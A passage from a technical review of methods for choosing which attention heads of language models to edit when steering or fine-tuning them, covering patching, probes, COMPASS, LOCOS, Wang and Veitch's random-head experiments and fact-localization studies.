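Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to the three possible verdicts on a claim, and the first verdict is correct. Zeroing head A changes these to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The verdict is the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty) rises from 0.39 to 0.97. Zeroing head B changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The model now confidently gives the wrong verdict, but the entropy is still 0.39. Ranking by accuracy therefore selects head B, and ranking by uncertainty selects head A.

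Because S_h takes an absolute value, a head whose removal makes the model more certain gets the same score as one whose removal makes it equally less certain. That is reasonable for finding heads involved in uncertainty, but someone steering a model to reduce its overconfidence would need the sign of the change.

### Interactions between heads

All these scores change one head at a time, while steering usually edits dozens together. Extending the Taylor expansion to several heads shows what the scores leave out. If δ₁ to δ_K are the changes to K heads, the combined effect is approximately

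Σ δᵢ · ∇ᵢm + ½ Σ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ_{i<j} δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

Attribution patching estimates the first sum, and exact patching of single heads captures the first two. The third sum covers interactions between pairs of heads, and no score for a single head includes it. With 48 heads there are 1,128 pairs, and with 1,024 heads there are 523,776, too many to measure one by one. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out because they don't affect a ranking of single heads, although they do affect how well the selected heads work together.

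The interactions also matter more as steering gets stronger. If every edit doubles in size, the first sum doubles and the other two quadruple. A ranking that predicts the effect of small edits reasonably well may therefore fail at the strengths that head-level steering often uses.

Pruning results show that heads that are dispensable individually can have a large effect when removed together. Michel and colleagues could remove only about 20% of all heads from their translation model before performance dropped sharply, even though hardly any single head mattered. In BERT, a text-understanding model, the figure was about 40%.

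When pruning heads, *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recomputes the scores after every removal, because each removal changes the gradients and activations the scores are based on. The same approach would work for steering, by editing the top-scoring head, scoring the remaining heads with that edit in place, and repeating. Choosing 48 heads this way with attribution patching and 50 pairs would take 2,450 forward passes and 2,400 backward passes, which is much less compute than one exact sweep. This would account for the heads already chosen, but it could still miss two heads that have no effect separately but a large effect together.

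## Ranking heads by the effect of the planned edit

Patching and knockout test a head by making a different change from the one a steering method will make, which is usually to add a fixed vector at every token. A head can matter a great deal to the model's normal computation and still respond badly to that vector. The alternative is to score the edit itself:

S_h = m(z ← z + αv) − m

Here m is the outcome, as before, and αv is the edit planned for head h.

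Patching can give a high score to a head even when the planned edit to that head would do nothing. Suppose a head's output has a single entry. On half the prompt pairs, the entry rises by 1 and later layers respond positively to a rise. On the other half, it falls by 1 and later layers respond positively to a fall. Patching helps on every pair, so the head gets a high score. But the rises and falls cancel in the mean difference, so the planned edit is zero.

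One can measure S_h by running the model with each head edited in turn, or predict it from the model's weights and recorded activations. Measuring it accounts for all of the edit's effects on later layers but takes far more computation.

### Measuring the effect at each head

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, chose heads by measurement for PASTA, a method that lets a user highlight part of a prompt. At each selected head, PASTA multiplies the attention weights on all the other tokens by 0.01, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. If the highlighted words had 10% of a head's attention, they now get about 92%. This changes where the head reads from and doesn't add a vector to z, but the same selection procedure would work for any edit:

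1. Take 1,000 training examples from each of several tasks.
2. Edit one head, run the task, and record the model's performance. Repeat for every head.
3. Rank the heads separately for each task.
4. Keep the heads that are among the top k in every ranking.

The four tasks were writing an answer in JSON (a structured data format), replacing gendered pronouns, naming a person's occupation from a biography, and answering from a new fact that contradicts an old one. On LLaMA-7B, setting k to 300, 400 or 500 left 25, 53 or 86 heads. Four unrelated rankings would share about 8, 24 and 58 heads, so chance alone does not explain the overlap. But k = 500 includes almost half the model's heads on each task, so at that setting the rule mainly excludes heads that rank low on at least one task.

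The table gives average scores over the four tasks, in percent.

| Heads steered | LLaMA-7B | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 45.0 |
| Best heads for the task being tested | 96.6 | 93.3 |
| Heads ranked highly on all four tasks | 95.5 | 85.2 |
| Heads ranked highly on at least one task | 92.2 | 88.2 |
| Heads ranked highly on the three other tasks | 85.9 | 77.8 |

Heads chosen without any data from the tested task still raised the average by 19 points on LLaMA-7B and 33 on GPT-J. On the JSON task, steering every head of LLaMA-7B did worse than not steering. Zhang and colleagues also compared the selected heads with whole layers and single heads. Neither comparison matches the number of selected heads, so neither can replace a random-head baseline.

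GPT-J's results on the JSON task show why the choice of outcome matters. Steering the heads that ranked highly on all four tasks raised the share of valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, but it lowered the share of answers that also named the right occupation from 25.1% to 18.6%, a drop that checking only the format would have missed. With heads chosen for the JSON task alone, the share of answers that met both criteria was 79.4%.

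The search takes a lot of compute. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) calculates that it requires over a million forward passes for 1,000 examples on Llama-3.1-8B. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports that PASTA's search takes about two hours, compared with one or two minutes for the paper's own selection rule.

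Heads can be ranked with fewer examples or fewer tests. LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON 95.0% of the time when heads were ranked on 200 examples, compared with 95.6% when they were ranked on 1,000. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, steer one whole layer at a time, keep the best few layers, and test individual heads only in those. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, keeping six layers takes 32 + 6 × 32 = 224 tests instead of 1,024. This method can miss a good head if other heads in its layer respond badly, and PASTA's results varied widely between heads in the same layer.

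Testing so many heads also makes it easy to select some that did well by chance. Suppose editing a head changes 10% of the outcomes on 1,000 examples, and each change is equally likely to correct an answer or break one. The measured change in accuracy then has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the best of 1,024 such heads would appear to improve accuracy by about 3 points, or about 7 points with only 200 examples. Requiring a head to do well on several tasks helps, since it is unlikely to do well on all of them by chance.

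A measured score also applies only to the edit strength (α) used in the test. Like single-head patching, it does not account for interactions between heads. An edit that works best with α = 15 on one head may need a much smaller α when applied to 48 heads.

### Predicting the effect from what the edit writes

COMPASS, the method that Dutta and colleagues developed for math problems, predicts each head's response without running the edited model. The researchers ask the model for a direct answer to each problem, record every head's output at the last token of the prompt, and grade the answers. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they used 800 problems that the model got right and 800 that it got wrong. The score then takes three steps:

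1. Compute θ and σ for each head as in Inference-Time Intervention, comparing correct with incorrect problems. Each unit of steering strength then adds W_h σθ to the residual stream.
2. Record how often each token comes first in the correct answers (p₊) and in the incorrect ones (p₋). Compute u = W_Uᵀ(p₊ − p₋), where W_U is the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into one logit per token.
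3. Score the head by s_h = u · (W_h σθ).

The score estimates how much the edit favors the opening tokens of correct answers over those of incorrect ones. For example, suppose "To" opens 60% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, "$" opens 10% and 50%, and other openings are equally common in both. If the edit raises the logit of "To" by 0.5 and lowers that of "$" by 0.25, the score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.3. The reverse edit would score −0.3, even if the head's outputs separated correctly answered problems from incorrectly answered ones equally well.

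Unlike probe accuracy, this score includes W_h and partly accounts for the output. It also doesn't depend on the units of z. But it replaces the gradient g in the first-order formula, g · (W_h v), with the fixed vector u. That would be accurate only if the head's contribution reached the unembedding matrix unaffected by later layers or the final normalization.

Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the scores aren't comparable across layers. They add up the positive scores in each layer, find that the totals rise sharply near the end of the network, and consider only groups of consecutive layers that include the last one. They choose the group and the steering strength on 300 separate problems, then steer the eight highest-scoring heads in that group. In the selections they show, all eight heads are in the last of 32 layers for Llama-3.1-8B and in the last two of 36 for Qwen3-4B.

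Low totals in earlier layers are weak evidence that steering there would fail. The contribution of a head in layer 15 might promote "To" only after later layers have processed it, and the totals computed with u would not include this effect. One could replace u with the actual gradient, which takes a backward pass per example. The calculation would then be attribution patching with the planned edit in place of the difference between two runs. It would account for later layers, though still only for small edits.

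### Results on math problems

The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K, on SVAMP (one-step arithmetic word problems) and on MATH-500 (harder problems in seven subjects). Fractional Reasoning, one of the baselines, steers every layer along a direction computed from prompts with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model and test | No steering | Heads with the best probes | Fractional Reasoning | COMPASS |
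|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 81.0 | 68.7 | 81.0 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 42.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, SVAMP | 81.0 | 44.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B, GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 65.4 | 88.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B, SVAMP | 74.7 | 64.0 | 85.6 | 79.3 |
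| Gemma 4 12B, MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 72.7 | 79.8 |

COMPASS raised accuracy in all nine settings, by an average of 14 points, while steering the heads with the best probes lowered it in eight. Dutta and colleagues emphasize MATH-500, where steering the probe-selected heads reduced accuracy from 40.8% to 23.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% on Qwen3-4B. Their main table gives slightly higher starting accuracies than these figures from their text, but the drops are large either way.

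These drops don't show that ranking by probe accuracy selects bad heads, because the two methods differ in other ways. The paper's main text describes the baseline as steering along the probe direction, but the appendix describes it as using the same mean-difference direction as COMPASS. If the main text is right, the baseline used a different vector as well as different heads. The baseline also selected heads from the whole model, while COMPASS could restrict its selection to layers that did well on the separate problems.

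The strength of the edit may matter even more. The researchers tried values of α between 8 and 32 for the baseline and reported the best result, which was 19 points less accurate than the unsteered model. Every strength they tried therefore lowered accuracy by at least that much. A weaker edit to the same heads might have done no damage, or even helped.

The ablations are better evidence about selection because they hold the layers and α fixed. On MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B, the unsteered model scored 40.8%. Steering the selected heads gave 45.0%, and steering eight random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%. Steering the selected heads along random directions gave 39.7%. The 4.2-point gain from the selected heads is 21 of the 500 problems, so it is not very precise, but the random heads gained only 0.3 points.

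Effects on GSM8K were larger. With Llama-3.1-8B, steering only the top-ranked head raised accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, and steering all eight raised it to 83.7%. Reversing the direction of the edit at the selected heads lowered accuracy to 46.8%. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B scored 53.8% without steering, 77.6% with steering, and 28.0% with the edit reversed.

### Better reasoning or a different opening word

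Dutta and colleagues give higher scores to heads whose edit changes the first word of the answer. This is a narrower measure than their paper's subtitle, "Finding Where Reasoning Lives in Language Models", suggests. In their illustration, correct answers tend to begin with "To" and incorrect ones with "$". "To" often begins a sentence such as "To find the total, we need to…", after which the model works through the problem before answering.

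The models are prompted to answer directly, and Qwen3-4B is also told not to show any working or explanation. When steered with COMPASS, they write a short derivation anyway. On GSM8K, the average response grew from 93 to 143 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and from 68 to 138 for Qwen3-4B. Asking the models to reason step by step instead gave accuracies of 83.4% and 92.3%, close to COMPASS's 83.7% and 89.8%. Much of the gain could therefore come from getting the model to show its working when the prompt discourages it.

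The location of the edit supports this explanation. Only attention moves information between tokens, so a vector added to a head in the last layer can't directly affect computation at later tokens. It can change the rest of the answer only by changing which token the model writes next. When COMPASS edits only the last layer, its entire gain must therefore come through the tokens the model writes.

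The mean-difference direction may have a related problem, because a direction labeled "correctness" could largely encode whether the model is about to show its working. If the model gets more problems right when it shows its working, the activations before correct answers will differ from those before incorrect answers partly for that reason.

The paper doesn't report the obvious control of starting every answer with "To", or raising the logit of "To" directly, without changing any heads. If that worked as well as COMPASS, there would be no need to choose heads. The ablations don't rule this out, because random heads and random directions also fail to promote "To" reliably. The gains on new problem sets don't rule it out either, because showing one's working would help there too. For example, Qwen3-4B rose from 65.6% to 80.4% on GSM-Plus, which contains altered GSM8K problems.

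COMPASS still comes close to the accuracy of step-by-step prompting in several settings and generates 20% to 70% fewer tokens. It also beats Fractional Reasoning by a wide margin on GSM8K with Gemma 4 12B. On Qwen3-4B, however, Fractional Reasoning comes within 1.5 points of COMPASS on all three tests without selecting any heads.

### Scoring what a head already writes

Two related methods use the unembedding matrix to score a head's normal output. These scores can also predict the effect of steering that multiplies z by 1 + α, because the direct change in a token's logit is approximately α times the head's existing contribution to that logit.

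Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, developed LOCOS to find heads that retrieve information from long texts. They were interested in questions that share no key words with the relevant passage. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to France. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" but write information that favors "Yuki", so its attention weights alone don't reveal what it contributes. For each token j in the text, LOCOS computes

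φ_j = a_j u_y · (W_h v_j)

where a_j is the attention weight on token j, v_j is the vector the head extracts there, and u_y is the row of the unembedding matrix for the correct answer token. The head's score is the sum of φ_j over the relevant passage minus the sum over the rest of the text, scaled to the same length.

LOCOS was tested by ablation, not steering. On Qwen3-8B, disabling its 50 top-ranked heads by replacing their query vectors with averages reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers from 0.401 to 0.000. The overlap was 0.292 with the best earlier ranking, which selects heads that copy the word they attend to, and at least 0.358 with random heads. It was 0.148 with a version of LOCOS that used only attention weights, so including what the head writes does improve the ranking on this model.

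Ranking heads by the effect of the planned edit doesn't always help. On Gemma-3-27B, disabling 20 heads chosen by attention alone reduced the overlap to 0.118, while disabling 20 chosen by LOCOS left it at 0.369. Gema and colleagues tried correcting for later layers with a learned linear map. This closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads but made the top of the ranking worse, so ignoring later layers doesn't fully explain the gap.

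Ranking heads this way also risks circularity, because removing heads that write toward the answer will naturally make the answer less likely. As a check, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 lowest-scoring heads, which they describe as writing toward the answer from irrelevant parts of the text, and performance stayed near the original level. The check is weaker if the bottom 50 include many heads that read the right passage but write against the answer, since those heads also get negative scores.

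In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) edited the heads they selected. Their method starts with a list of words for a concept, such as country names, and takes the corresponding rows of the unembedding matrix. It then approximates each head's contributions to the residual stream as a combination of those rows. At each step, it adds the row that best matches what remains unexplained and refits the combination, usually for 50 steps. A head's score is the share of the variation in its contributions that the final combination explains.

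The edit reverses the sign of the selected heads' outputs to suppress a concept, or multiplies the outputs by 5 to strengthen it. In Mistral-7B, reversing the outputs of 32 heads selected with a list of toxic words reduced the number of toxic responses to 66% of the original on one set of prompts and 49% on another. Heads selected by their average logit for the same words gave 71% and 68%, and random heads gave 113% and 95%. The random baseline is fairly strict because it used ten sets of heads, all drawn from the same layers as the selected heads and excluding them.

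Strengthening selected heads also worked in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes images. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by 5 increased the number of color, sentiment or quantity words by more than 60% in each case, with little loss in caption quality. This is direct evidence that a score based on heads' outputs can find good places to edit, at least when the goal is to change how often certain words appear.

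Many steering goals, such as truthfulness, have no such word list. True and false answers often use the same vocabulary and begin with the same word, so neither a list of concept words nor COMPASS's first-token comparison gives a clear target. One would instead have to compare the probabilities of whole answers, and either trace the gradient of that comparison back to each head or measure the edit's effect on it directly.

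## The view that head choice matters little when the edit is trained

Ranking heads is worthwhile only if some are much better to edit than others. Wang and Veitch's experiments support this assumption for fixed edits. For trained edits, they found that editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the 16 with the most accurate probes. If so, a successful trained edit is very weak evidence that its heads play a special role in the behavior.

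### The same random heads under two kinds of edit

Wang and Veitch followed the Inference-Time Intervention recipe on Alpaca-7B, using 60% of the TruthfulQA questions for training. They compared the 16 heads with the most accurate probes against 16 random sets of 16 heads. They first applied the fixed mean-difference edit to each set at a range of strengths. Editing the selected heads gave clearly higher True\*Info scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), while editing the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

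That p-value is hard to take literally, because ranking one selected set against 16 random sets can't give one below 1/17, or about 0.06. A figure this small must come from counting the scores at different strengths separately or from assuming a distribution for the scores. Still, the gap was large, as a defender of probe accuracy would predict.

They then looked for the best edit that each set of heads allows. For this they used IPO (identity preference optimization), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. For a question x with a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻, let

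r = log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

where π₀ is the original model's probability for an answer and π is the edited model's. Training minimizes the sum of (r − 1/(2τ))² over all pairs. With τ = 0.1, the target for r is 5, so the odds of the true answer over the false one should become about 148 times what they were. With τ = 0.5, the largest value they tried, the target is 1, or about 2.7 times the original odds. Overshooting the target is penalized as heavily as falling short, which discourages the edit from changing the model more than necessary.

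The edit itself started as a change to the weights. A rank-1 update adds baᵀ to a layer's output projection W, where a and b are trained vectors. If o is the stack of all the head outputs in the layer, the update adds (a · o)b to the residual stream. Nothing in that vector belongs to a particular head, so Wang and Veitch replaced b with Wb and cut the new b into one piece per head:

(a · o)Wb = (a · o)(W₁b₁ + W₂b₂ + … + W_H b_H)

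This is the same as adding (a · o)b_h to the output of each head h. If b_h is zero for every head except the chosen ones, the weight update edits only those heads. The vector b_h acts as a steering vector, and its strength, a · o, now varies with the input.

At the 16 selected heads, the trained edit did far better than the fixed one. It came close to the best result in the study, which came from a rank-1 update to the output projections of all 32 layers. But the trained edit often did just as well at the random sets of heads, where the fixed edit had mostly failed.

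The all-layers update leaves the feed-forward layers and the rest of the attention weights frozen, although Wang and Veitch describe it as fine-tuning the entire model. The update still gave what they call a nearly perfect trade-off between truthful and informative answers, so fine-tuning more of the model could have improved the result only slightly.

### How the fixed edit confounds place and quality

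If probe-selected heads outperform random heads under a fixed edit, the reason could be their location in the model or the quality of their steering vectors. Selected heads tend to get better vectors because the probe and the mean difference are both derived from the same activations.

A rough calculation shows how large the second difference can be. Suppose a head's average outputs on true and false answers lie δ standard deviations apart, and its 128 entries vary independently. With n₊ true and n₋ false answers, the cosine between the estimated mean difference and the real one is about

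δ / √(δ² + 128(1/n₊ + 1/n₋))

The training questions have roughly 1,570 true and 2,010 false answers. At a head with δ = 0.1, where the best linear probe could reach only 52% accuracy, the cosine is about 0.25, so most of the edit is noise. At a head with δ = 1, where the best probe could reach 69%, the cosine is 0.93.

Noise is probably only part of the explanation. In this calculation, a head that a probe can read with 60% accuracy already gets a cosine of 0.80. The true figure may be lower because answers to the same question resemble one another, but many random heads should still have had usable estimates of their mean difference. For some heads, even a perfect estimate may be the wrong vector, because later layers may respond to a different direction that the head could also write. Training searches for that direction directly, and when Wang and Veitch trained the edit, most of the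 gap between selected and random heads disappeared.

The size of the residual stream helps explain why the search can succeed at an arbitrary head. In Alpaca-7B, a head can write any vector in a 128-dimensional subspace of a stream with 4,096 entries. Let g again be the gradient of the outcome with respect to the stream. If the subspace were random, the best direction in it would have a cosine of about √(128/4,096), or 0.18, with g. A direction chosen without regard to g would typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016. For small edits of the same length in the stream, a trained vector could therefore change the outcome about 11 times as much as an arbitrary vector at the same head.

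### What five single heads show

Editing sixteen heads may give training too much freedom, since it would not be surprising if editing half the heads in a model could produce any behavior. Wang and Veitch therefore repeated the search with one head at a time. Of 24 heads drawn at random, five matched the all-layers update, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

This is the paper's best evidence against inferring location from successful edits. Suppose someone had tried only one of those five heads. The edit would have been tightly constrained and almost optimal, and they would naturally have concluded that the model represents truthfulness in that head. They would have concluded the same about any of the other four heads if they had tried it instead, and presumably about many more among the other 1,000.

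The single-head results also count against the stronger claim that head choice doesn't matter. Nineteen of the 24 heads fell short, even though Wang and Veitch took each head's best score. If about 21% of heads are good enough alone, a random set of 16 contains at least one of them about 98% of the time, and training can concentrate the edit there. That could be why random sets did so well. The 21% figure is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 42%, but it suggests that choice matters little when editing 16 heads and considerably more when editing only one.

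The 24 heads also provide little evidence about whether probe accuracy helps. The 16 top-ranked heads are 1.6% of the total, so a random draw of 24 would include 0.4 of them on average. The experiment shows that a head can be a good target without an accurate probe, but it can't show whether heads with accurate probes succeed more often than one time in five.

What the results rule out depends on what "localized" means. In the weakest sense, a behavior is localized at a head if an edit there can change it, so any successful edit trivially proves localization. In the strongest sense, the head must be the only such place, or at least a necessary one. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require the strong sense, because otherwise a change elsewhere could make the model untruthful without showing up in those heads. Wang and Veitch accept that there may be useful definitions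 between these two, but they see none that would let a behavior be localized at a place no better than a random one.

### How far the result extends

The trained edit is much more flexible than a steering vector. Only the vector b is restricted to the chosen heads, while a, which sets the strength, covers every head in the layer. An edit at one head therefore has 4,096 trained entries in a and 128 in b. It could use an informative head to detect that a false answer is likely, then apply the correction at an uninformative head in the same layer. The five successful heads may have carried little information about truthfulness themselves, but the edit could also use information from the rest of the layer.

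Wang and Veitch mention that one could use a constant strength instead, but they preferred the flexible version because it is closer to the best possible edit. That choice is reasonable for testing whether a successful edit establishes location, but less helpful to someone who plans to add a constant trained offset. For that kind of edit, Yin and colleagues report better results from choosing heads by scaling factors or probe accuracy than from choosing them at random. However, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that selection helped less with ReFT, another trained edit, than with fixed edits.

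The probe-selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes. An edit can make a true answer more probable than a false one while both remain too improbable for the model to generate. A simpler possible explanation is that IPO trains the relative probabilities of fixed answers, and multiple choice measures almost the same thing, so the selected heads may have done slightly better at what the edit was trained to do. This may also partly explain why Yin and colleagues, who scored TruthfulQA by multiple choice, found a clearer benefit from selection.

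This evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and one property. TruthfulQA might be an easy case for random heads, because its questions are built around misconceptions. A general push toward debunking could improve many answers at once, and training might be able to produce that push through almost any heads. Head choice could matter more for a behavior that requires the model to retrieve or combine particular facts.

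A single counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't by itself establish where a behavior is located. Showing that random heads are generally as good as selected ones would require evidence from many models and tasks, and there is some evidence against it from outside language-only models. *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning two of the 16 heads in each block of a model that processes images, where randomly chosen heads generalized worse than selected ones.

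Two edits that score equally well on a benchmark may also differ in robustness. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) trained models to forget or change facts by updating different sets of components, and report stark differences in the results. They were concerned that an edit to components chosen for their effect on the output might fail when someone extracts the fact another way. Wang and Veitch's comparison doesn't test this kind of robustness.

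These results support choosing heads carefully when the edit is fixed. The fixed edit mostly had no effect when applied to the random sets of heads, and a user limited to that edit can't benefit from a different vector that would have worked at the same heads. The alternative is to train the edit, which took two passes over 6,560 answer pairs in this study.

### The same problem in editing facts

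Researchers who edit factual knowledge in models had already run into a similar problem. They commonly find where a model stores a fact and then change the weights there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether finding the location helps with the edit, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It adds noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model can no longer produce the fact. In one example, the probability the model gave to "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle fell from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores the feed-forward outputs of a few neighboring layers to their original values and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

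The experiment edited facts with ROME, which makes a rank-1 change to the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If a fact's location were a good guide to editing it, the edits should have worked best in layers where restoring the activations had the largest effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between editing success and the restoration effect was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the restoration effect raised this only to 94.8%.

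These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% of the maximum at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for causal tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% may come from the difference between the last layer and all the others.

The follow-up experiments by Hase and colleagues are less open to this objection. They tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and reinforcing it. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for causal tracing to explain, but causal tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which closely resembles causal tracing.

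Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing addresses where a model carries information about a fact, while editing addresses where an intervention can change the model's output. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that has accumulated in others, or as they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Wang and Veitch's results with random heads fit this explanation well.

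The parallel with choosing heads is inexact. ROME changes feed-forward weights in whole layers, and Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing one fact predicts the best layer for editing that fact. Head rankings average over many examples, and averages seem to be a better guide. ROME's default layer came from averaged tracing results, and it works very well. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared average tracing results with average editing success in models that generate text by filling in masked words. The best layers for editing overlapped with those that tracing identified but didn't match exactly, so Park and Jo chose their layers by measuring editing success directly.

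### When the location is known in advance

A defender of localization could reply that causal tracing had identified the wrong location for the facts. Comparing it with a second localization method wouldn't show whether that was so. As *LACUNA* (2026) points out, such a comparison measures only whether the two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, got around this by deciding for themselves where a model would store new information:

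1. They fine-tuned a model on 90% of a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors.
2. They taught it the other 10% while updating only a random tenth of its value vectors, which are the vectors that feed-forward layers combine to form their output.
3. They made it unlearn that 10% by updating either the same value vectors or a different random tenth.

Knowing the right location made no significant difference in an experiment with two models, four unlearning methods and two measures of success, where every p-value was above 0.3. The experiment used only five random seeds, so it could have missed small differences. It also allowed training to change a tenth of all value vectors, which leaves plenty of freedom, and it excluded attention heads.

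In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 800 weight matrices from the attention heads and feed-forward layers of Mistral-7B and froze the rest. Fine-tuning the matrices that their analysis had identified as important for the task worked better than fine-tuning the whole model, but not substantially better than fine-tuning 800 random matrices with the same mix of types. They argue that this is probably because the important components change during fine-tuning, particularly in attention, so a selection made beforehand freezes some that would have become useful.

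Larger selections did beat random choice in Chen and colleagues' experiments. On arithmetic, accuracy improved substantially when they first fine-tuned the whole model, identified the components that were important afterwards, and then trained only those components, starting from the original weights. Steering leaves the weights frozen, so components can't change roles in quite the way they can during fine-tuning. But heads for a trained edit can similarly be selected by how a trial round of training uses them, as LoFiT does with its scaling factors.

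## Whether the criteria select the same heads

Criteria based on similar interventions tend to select the same heads, but they share few heads with criteria based only on activations. The formulas used to calculate the scores explain much of this pattern.

### What the formulas have in common

Take one head and one outcome m. Let d be the head's mean difference between the two sets of inputs, σ the spread of its outputs along d within each set, and ∇m the gradient of m with respect to the head's output z. Three of the scores are then approximately:

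- Activation difference: ‖d‖
- Probe accuracy: Φ(‖d‖ / 2σ)
- Attribution patching: ∇m · d = ‖∇m‖ ‖d‖ cos(∇m, d)

The probe formula gives the share of individual examples that the probe classifies correctly. It assumes that the outputs have a bell-shaped distribution, that the two sets are the same size, and that the probe uses the component of z along d.

Write γ for ‖∇m‖ cos(∇m, d), the rate at which the outcome changes as the head moves along d. The attribution score then splits into two factors:

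∇m · d = (‖d‖ / σ) × (σγ)

The first factor alone determines probe accuracy. The second is how much the outcome changes when the head's activation moves one standard deviation along d, which is about the shift that one unit of steering strength produces in Inference-Time Intervention. Attribution patching therefore multiplies how readable a head is by how strongly the output responds to changes in it.

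This factoring is exact only if the gradient is the same for every pair of inputs. In practice, attribution patching multiplies each pair's difference δᵢ by that pair's gradient ∇ᵢm and then averages, which gives

mean(δᵢ · ∇ᵢm) = d · mean(∇ᵢm) + c

where c is the covariance between differences and gradients, added up over the entries of z. If c is large, a head can have a high attribution score even though d is zero. Neither the activation difference nor a linear probe would be likely to select that head.

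Learned scaling factors are closer to knockout. When training starts, the scaling vector A is almost zero, and the gradient of m with respect to A is z ⊙ ∇m. The entries of this gradient add up to z · ∇m, which differs only in sign from the first-order estimate of the knockout effect, −z · ∇m.

LoFiT, however, scores a head by the norm of A, in which entries of opposite sign don't cancel. Suppose z = (3, 3) and ∇m = (0.1, −0.1). The gradient for A is (0.3, −0.3). Its entries sum to zero, so the estimated knockout effect is zero, but its norm is 0.42, and training would strengthen one entry of z and weaken the other. The scores also diverge as training continues, because all the heads' factors change together.

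Knockout and scaling factors depend on a head's whole output z, while the other three scores depend on how z differs between the two sets. A head that writes the same vector on every input can therefore score highly on the first two but not on the others.

### An example with three heads

The invented numbers below show how easily the rankings can differ. The last column is σγ, the effect of moving the head by one standard deviation.

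| Head | Difference | Spread | Gradient along the difference | Probe accuracy | Attribution | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 0.02 | 60% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 84% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 69% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If only one head can be edited, activation difference selects head A, probe accuracy selects head B and attribution selects head C. Activation difference and probe accuracy rank the three heads in opposite orders. Head A's outputs differ most between the two sets, but they also vary so much within each set that a probe classifies them poorly. Head B's outputs are easy to classify because they vary little within each set, but the head has little effect on the model's output.

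The criteria disagree less if one can edit two heads. The activation difference and attribution then both select A and C, and the probe selects B and C. Overlap between top-K lists tends to grow with K, so an overlap figure means little without K and the number of heads in the model.

All the rankings would agree if every head had the same spread and the same gradient along its difference. Real heads seem far from this. Cai and colleagues found hundreds of heads with perfect probes for a single formatting rule. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that patching scores cluster at zero, with a long tail of a few heads that have a measurable effect. If hundreds of heads are readable and only a few are influential, the 32 most readable heads probably include few of the most influential.

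### Readable and influential heads in code generation

The most direct comparison of probe accuracy with knockout comes from Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*. They wanted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write Python code with fewer security holes, and they studied five types:

- Path traversal: a file name supplied by a user reaches files outside the intended folder.
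- Cross-site scripting: text from one user runs as a script in another user's browser.
- Code injection: the program executes text that a user typed.
- Improper certificate validation: the program doesn't properly check the identity of the server it connects to.
- Unsafe deserialization: loading a data file can run code hidden in it.

They sampled several programs for each task and labeled them as safe or vulnerable with CodeQL, a tool that analyzes code without running it. They then trained a probe on each head's average output over a program's tokens. For knockout, they set one head's output to zero at every token of the response and measured

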